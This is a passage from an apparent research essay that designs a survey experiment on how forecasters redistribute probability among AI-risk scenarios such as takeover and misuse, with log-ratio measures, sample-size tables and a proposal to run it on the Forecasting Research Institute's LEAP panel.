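| No AI catastrophe | 75 | 71.25 | 70 | 75 |
| **Total AI risk** | **25** | **28.75** | **30** | **25** |

For each pair of old entries A and B, the analyst computes

d = ln(P₁(A) / P₁(B)) − ln(P₀(A) / P₀(B))

For takeover against "no AI catastrophe", d is 0 under both proportional rescaling and a residual draw. It is ln(75/70), or +0.069, under addition, and −0.54 under displacement, where all 5 points come from takeover.

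Becker and colleagues averaged differences between raw ratios, so their result depends on which entry is the numerator. If one person moves from 1:1 to 4:1 and another from 1:1 to 1:4, their changes are equal and opposite, but the ratios change by +3 and −0.75, which average more than +1. The logarithms of the ratios change by +1.39 and −1.39, which average zero.

The average d in the control group estimates the effect of news and second thoughts, so the analyst subtracts it from the averages of the other groups. But the rule concerns individuals, and in the prize experiment opposite deviations may well have cancelled out in the average. The analyst can therefore also compare how widely d varies in each group. Suppose 90% of the control group's values of d for takeover against misuse lie between −0.4 and +0.4. If 25% of the full group falls outside that band, instead of the expected 10%,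 then roughly 15 in every 100 people changed the ratio detectably because of the scenario or the form. This comparison would miss smaller changes that stay within the band.

The analyst needs to set a rule for zeros in advance, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The usual fix is to add a small constant, but the result then depends on which constant the analyst chooses. If misuse goes from 2% to 0%, substituting 0.5% for the zero gives d = −1.39, and substituting 0.1% gives −3.0. It is safer to include a follow-up question for anyone who enters a zero, with the options "impossible" and "less than 1 in 1,000". The reverse Bayesian formula does not apply to an old entry that a respondent rated impossible on the first list, so the analyst excludes that entry from her ratios. An entry that goes from positive to impossible is a violation, and no logarithm is needed to detect it.

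Every answer, like "less than 1 in 1,000", covers a range of values. A respondent who writes 12% in whole numbers may mean anything from 11.5% to 12.5%, and one whose answers all end in 0 or 5 may be several points off. The analyst can check whether at least one pair of exact lists consistent with the respondent's answers has constant ratios. With whole percentages, the addition column passes this check for takeover against "no AI catastrophe", because 12 to 75 and 12 to 70 could both be rounded from a ratio of about 0.165. With futures out of 1,000, the ranges of possible ratios no longer overlap, and addition fails.

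Bayes factors would also be more useful with a more specific alternative hypothesis. The competing hypotheses here predict exact values, so the analyst can compare how well the data fit an average d of 0 and one of +0.069, instead of testing 0 against a vague alternative of "some change" under which large effects are likely.

### How many people it takes

In the example, proportional rescaling predicts a total of 28.75%, addition 30% and a residual draw 25%. Proportional rescaling is therefore 1.25 points from addition and 3.75 points from a residual draw. The number of people required in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of D points with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, is about

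n = 15.7 × s² / D²

where s is the standard deviation of individual changes in total AI risk between the two lists.

| s (points) | Rescaling or addition? (1.25 points) | Rescaling or residual draw? (3.75 points) | Addition or residual draw? (5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 161 | 18 | 11 |
| 8 | 643 | 72 | 41 |
| 15 | 2,261 | 252 | 142 |

The value of s for AI risk estimates is unknown, and the control group would be the first to measure it. Answers at the 2026 summit had a standard deviation of 24 points between people. If two answers from the same person correlate at 0.8, s is about 15. An s of 8 would require a correlation of about 0.94. Christiano's remark that he might say 33% one day and 66% another suggests that even 15 could be too low for some people. Following the same people would still take fewer participants than comparing the answers of different people, which would mean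 using the full 24 points as s and surveying about 5,800 people in each group to separate rescaling from addition.

The study needs fewer people when the old total and the new credence are both high, because the predictions from rescaling and addition then differ more. If the old total is 25% and the new scenario gets 10%, the predictions differ by 2.5 points, and with s = 8 the study needs 161 people per group. If the old total is 60% and the new scenario still gets 10%, it needs 28 per group.

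People with high totals tend to be specialists who already know the scenario. The best candidates worry a good deal about AI but don't follow the literature. Many of the Harvard audience, who averaged 50.5%, may have fit that description. The main comparison excludes anyone who already knows the scenario. If that rules out half the recruits, a study that needs four groups of 643 has to start with about 5,100 people.

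Displacement takes far fewer people to detect if it is common. Assuming d for takeover has a standard deviation of 0.5, a study would need 14 people per group if everyone took all 5 points from takeover. If only one person in five did so, the average d would move by about −0.11, and the study would need about 340 per group. A study of a few hundred people could therefore show whether new scenarios take their probability mostly from old ones or from the residual, though it could not distinguish rescaling from addition.

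### LEAP as a vehicle

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, already has a panel that could be used for such a study. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel as a three-year project. Panel members answer monthly surveys. The white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), has an appendix of survey questions, so later waves can reuse their wording. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

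Not all panelists answer every time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Splitting the experts and superforecasters into four groups would put about 84 people in each. With s at 8, the test could then detect a difference of about 3.5 points, just enough to distinguish rescaling from a residual draw in the example. With the public sample, it could detect a difference of about 2 points, and members of the public are more likely to be encountering a scenario for the first time.

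The panel asked about catastrophe in its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years:

| By the end of | If AI progress to 2030 is slow (%) | If it is rapid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 | 1 |
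| 2050 | 1 | 5 |
| 2100 | 2 | 10 |

Each column is conditional on a particular speed of progress, so neither gives a total AI risk. To get a total, a forecaster has to weight the columns by how likely she thinks each speed is. If she uses the 2100 figures and considers only these two cases, a 30% chance of rapid progress gives a total of 4.4%, and a 50% chance gives 6%. Changing her mind about the speed of progress alone would then raise her total by 1.6 percentage points, and an analyst might mistake the increase for a response to a new danger.

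The question also has no separate entries for different scenarios and no "other" entry, so its answers can't be used to calculate ratios between dangers. A different question came with the closest thing to a list, but it concerned a much smaller event, one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

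The threshold of a tenth of humanity is also a problem for the 2025 scenarios. Neither a coup nor the milder version of gradual disempowerment has to kill that many people, so a panellist who first heard of either one in May 2026 could correctly leave her answer unchanged. Panellists in the same wave were also asked about democracies becoming authoritarian, and the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest would do so by 2040 if progress is rapid. But that figure can't serve as an entry in a partition, because a country can become authoritarian without an AI-enabled coup, and the same future can also contain a mass-death catastrophe.

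Even with a better form, the experts' totals are too low for a panel of this size to distinguish proportional rescaling from addition. If the institute asked for the ratios between named dangers, the panel could test whether those ratios stay the same.

The test would have to ask panellists directly for their own credences. Some forecasting questions about events that are hard to verify instead ask what the panel will later judge to have happened, because that can be scored. The institute revised its launch report after readers pointed out that it had presented the answers to such a question as plain probabilities. If a panellist expects the others to read a new paper, her prediction of their opinions can change even if the paper doesn't change her own view of the danger.

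*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the institute did not repeat a question from its first wave, in the summer of 2025, until its eighth. This study should put its two lists in consecutive waves to limit the news that arrives between them, though even a month is long enough for something important to happen. Two days after the ninth wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Panellists in any group could have heard about that, and the control group's second list would show how far it moved people who had not read about any new scenario.
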